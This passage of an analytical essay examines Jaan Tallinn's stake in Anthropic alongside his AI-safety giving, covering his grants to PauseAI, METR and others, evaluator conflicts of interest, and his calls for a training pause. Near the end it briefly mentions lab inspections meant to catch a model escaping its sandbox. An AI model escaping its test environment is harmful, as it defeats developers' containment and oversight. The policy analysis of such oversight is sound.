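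In April 2023 he gave Semafor a different reason: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." By then he thought the plan had failed, because people in the industry worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public. He still considered Anthropic more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such models. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train a new model, which would restrict Anthropic too. That November, after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Tallinn said the world should not rely on voluntary governance schemes.

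In April 2026, Tallinn described his current strategy to Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*. Tallinn had started by funding a few niche groups, then tried to make the subject respectable in universities, and later lobbied legislators. Lobbying had made little progress with the current US administration, so he was turning to the public, hoping that voters would demand rules.

### The argument as five premises

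Tallinn's remarks don't add up to a complete argument for both investing and giving. A reasonable reconstruction has five premises:

1. AI companies would raise the money anyway. Tallinn implies this when he talks of displacing other money.
2. An investor who cares about safety displaces one who doesn't. He stated this in 2023.
3. A stake brings access and influence. He implied this in 2023, when he said he had wanted an Anthropic director who represented his worries, but he has since played down his influence.
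4. Returns on the shares can pay for safety work. This is a reconstruction.
5. Delegating the grants limits the effect of his financial interests on them. This is also a reconstruction.

### Displacing other money

Suppose Tallinn put $30 million into Anthropic's first round, and other investors would have supplied $20 million of that if he had stayed out. He then displaced $20 million and gave Anthropic an extra $10 million to build AI with, which speeds up the AI race. The displaced investors still have their $20 million and may put it into another AI company. His investment changes who owns Anthropic, but it may not reduce the amount of money in the industry from investors who are indifferent to safety.

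Google's $300 million investment shows that Anthropic could attract other investors by 2023. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic could have done so in May 2021, when the company was new and had no product. Tallinn also led the 2021 round, and a lead investor can persuade hesitant investors to join, so he may have brought Anthropic more money than he invested.

Tallinn worried at the time about adding a competitor, and his later account of the race supports that worry. He told Hsu's podcast that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had once hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use it to make AI safer. The plan failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, because no lab was far ahead anymore. A company that slowed down alone would just drop out of the race. Tallinn therefore counts Anthropic, whose first round he led, among the reasons that slowing down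 became so hard.

One reply is that OpenAI had already ended DeepMind's lead, and that the people leaving OpenAI would probably have started a company with or without him. Anthropic may also have made the race less reckless. In 2026 it delayed the release of its Mythos model, and Tallinn called the delay the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies won't regulate themselves. But he can't take much credit for Anthropic's caution while arguing that it would have raised the money without him. If his investment was decisive, he shares responsibility for both the caution and the extra competition.

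Caution can also make a company more competitive. Tallinn said leaders who acknowledge the risk find it easier to recruit, because many talented researchers take it seriously. He cited the billions Mark Zuckerberg had paid for AI staff as some evidence that dismissing the risk makes hiring more expensive. Anthropic's caution, which attracted Tallinn, may therefore have helped it advance faster.

### Access and influence

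Tallinn did not keep his seat on DeepMind's board after Google bought the company. He chose not to take a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would create a conflict of interest and interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Those are respectable reasons, but by declining he gave up his best chance of formal influence.

His informal influence also seems limited. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign the 2023 pause letter. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Semafor that the company's policy is not to sign petitions. By 2026 Tallinn thought that Anthropic's growth had left each stakeholder with "less and less voice", and that anyone living elsewhere would struggle to follow what was happening there. He had no direct part in the decision to delay Mythos. He said he doesn't think he can make an AI company do something it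 doesn't want to do.

Before the interview, Hsu asked an AI model about Tallinn's position. Its answer put his Anthropic stake at about $10 billion and listed a permanent observer seat on the board, which would let him attend meetings without voting. Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected either claim, so both remain guesses.

In the same interview, Tallinn quoted a friend's remark that the people who will decide the world's future would fit in an elevator. Judging by how he describes his own influence, Tallinn would not be one of those people. Weinberg later repeated the remark in *Anthropic's Elevator Problem*, a newsletter piece about the company's appeal to investors.

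Tallinn does have access to AI companies, and says he has good relationships with the leaders of the top ones. But he met people at OpenAI regularly without ever investing in it, so he evidently didn't need shares to be heard. Shares may help to keep a relationship going, since by April 2026 he had not spoken to Altman for about two years, but his move towards campaigning against what the labs were doing could explain that equally well.

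### Using the returns

The financial case for holding the shares is stronger. Tallinn estimates that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, compared with roughly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure. If he is right, selling a $1 billion stake would raise more, before tax, than the world spends on AI safety in a year. He would not have that option if he had refused to invest.

However, he has to sell in time for the money to matter, and he thinks the critical period is probably years away, not decades. Waiting for a higher price also means profiting from what he wants to stop, since the shares will probably gain most if Anthropic keeps training stronger models.

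It is also uncertain how much good the extra money would do. Tallinn told the podcast that technical safety research has often helped make AI more capable, and that donors can be much more certain that they will have an effect than that it will be good. This weakens the case for building a fortune to fund research. The concern applies less to public campaigning, which he now favours, though campaigns can also backfire.

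### Grants to critics and evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists contain several groups that could hurt Anthropic. Tallinn would probably avoid such groups if his investments governed his giving.

| Group | Work | Round | Outright | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful AI | 2026 | $1,017,000 | none |
| METR | Tests AI models for dangerous abilities | 2026 | $775,000 | $1,426,000 |
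| MIRI | Seeks an international treaty on AI | 2025 | $215,000 | $1,392,000 |
| AI Lab Watch | Monitors AI companies' safety practices | 2025 | $371,000 | none |

All these sums are Tallinn's. PauseAI Global's entry also includes $480,000 from Moskovitz, but the $1,017,000 is almost certainly Tallinn's. SFF names him first in joint entries. Matching pledges also appear in entries for Tallinn alone, and in joint entries they always go with the first figure.

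MIRI's $1,607,000 grant was less generous than it looks, because MIRI had already received $215,000 of it as a speculation grant and the rest depended on raising money from others. PauseAI Global's grant has no such condition and is the fourth-largest outright sum that Tallinn gave in the 2026 round.

That grant also conflicts most clearly with his financial interest. Suppose he owns $1 billion of Anthropic stock and a halt to training would halve its value. If the campaign raised the chance of a halt by only 0.2 percentage points, his expected loss would be $1 million, about the same as the grant. A much more effective campaign would cost him far more than he gave.

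Tallinn appears to want these groups to succeed, though a sceptic could reply that $1 million is a cheap way for a billionaire to look independent. He was funding MIRI before Anthropic existed, and the PauseAI grant fits the strategy he had described months earlier of building public demand.

The grants are much weaker evidence that the S-process would protect critics from a funder who wanted to silence them, because Tallinn has the final say. He also influences the process before anyone applies, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives applicants his priorities as guidance. The critics' funding therefore depends on his continued goodwill, and a group that relies on him may avoid offending him even if he never asks it to.

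### METR's conflict of interest

PauseAI is openly partisan, so its funders' interests matter less to how people judge its claims, but METR's work depends on outsiders trusting its findings. A favourable METR report on an Anthropic model, or a damaging one on a rival's, could raise the value of Tallinn's shares, and METR knows that he can stop funding it. This gives METR an incentive to favour Anthropic, which is a conflict of interest even if neither Tallinn nor METR ever acts on it.

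The severity of the conflict depends mainly on how much of METR's income comes from Anthropic's shareholders. Tallinn's grant is for general support, so it does not require METR to produce a particular evaluation. Nearly two-thirds of the $2.2 million is a matching pledge, which should make METR less dependent on him. But the conflict will remain if the matching donors are Anthropic employees who became rich through the listing.

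Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, makes a much stronger accusation in a post he calls an audit of the company's finances. He argues that METR depends on Anthropic's success because METR's funders rely on Moskovitz's Anthropic stock, and concludes that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll". This is an exaggeration, because a shareholder's gift is not the company's money and Anthropic cannot cancel it over a report it dislikes. Tallinn is also METR's only listed funder in SFF's 2026 round. But Bass's narrower point, that a donor's Anthropic shares can compromise an evaluator's independence, applies to Tallinn as well.

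Some evaluation money comes from the companies themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million, set up in late 2023 partly to support independent evaluations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into it, as did Tallinn and other philanthropists. A grant from a minority shareholder puts more distance between the evaluator and the company than this fund does.

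The conflict-of-interest rules that the 2021 participant described apply to Recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 announcement contains no similar rule for the funder. It lists Tallinn as the source of every grant but does not mention his shares in AI companies. Even if Tallinn kept those shares, SFF could publish his holdings next to any grant to a group that evaluates the companies, and he could give up his final adjustment for such grants.

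Personal ties are a separate problem. Tallinn attributed the elevator remark to a friend who is apparently Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Main Track Recommender in 2025. Nathan Labenz, another Recommender on that track, moderated the *jaan tallinn fireside chat 2018*, where he said he and Tallinn had first met eight years earlier. He also interviewed Tallinn for his podcast (Labenz, in *Pausing the AI Revolution*). These ties make the panel less independent of the funder than its changing membership might suggest, though they don't give either man a financial interest in Anthropic.

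SFF discloses on its website that Eric Rogstad, who advises Tallinn on the Initiative Committee's grants, will join Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety research in 2026. His biography there does not mention any plan for him to stand aside from decisions that affect Anthropic.

Moskovitz faces the same conflict and has handled it somewhat differently. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a New York Times article reporting that he was a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, whereas Tallinn chose not to take a board seat. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety", and he has publicly worried that Anthropic and AI are advancing too fast. According to Bass, he put his stock into the Good Ventures Foundation, where it grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion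 about 16 months later. If so, Moskovitz can no longer profit personally from those shares, but the foundation can still give away more when Anthropic does well. Tallinn has announced no such transfer, so he can still keep or give away any gain on his shares.

### Calls for a pause and the inspection prize

Tallinn has also used his public position to call for limits on the companies he invests in. He told Hsu that the 2023 letter asked for a pause of only six months partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute initiated a statement calling for broad support from scientists and the public before anyone rushes to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He defends both documents as one of the people behind them, which commits him more than a signature alone would.

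In December 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's listing, Tallinn went further and told the BBC that AI training "needs to stop," as reported by Dina. According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), he wants a moratorium on further training while people keep using existing models and prepare more carefully for the next steps. He also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to block the release of one of Anthropic's models.

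A moratorium might not hurt Anthropic's shareholders. The company could keep selling its existing models, save the cost of training new ones and face no new competitors with better technology. But its share price probably reflects the models investors expect it to build, so a long halt would likely lower it. Tallinn's support for blocking an Anthropic release is clearer evidence that he will speak against his financial interest, because blocking a release restricts Anthropic but not necessarily its rivals.

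The prize for starting inspections between labs is more cooperative. Labs would help inspect one another before deploying new models. Inspectors would look for security risks such as leaks from a lab or a model escaping its sandbox, the isolated computer environment where developers test it.

Rival labs have the expertise to find such problems and a motive to look for them. They also have a motive to learn one another's secrets, or to agree to overlook one another's failings, so the independent supervisors would have a difficult job. The inspections could still ease the problem Tallinn sees in the race. A lab that takes burdensome precautions now risks falling behind, and it might be more willing to take them if it could verify that its rivals were doing the same.

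Even the full $20 million would be trivial to companies as large as Anthropic and Google. It is more likely to motivate an outside organisation to design the inspections and persuade the labs to take part. Tallinn's shares and contacts might help him get Anthropic to listen to such a proposal, but he says he could not make the company agree.
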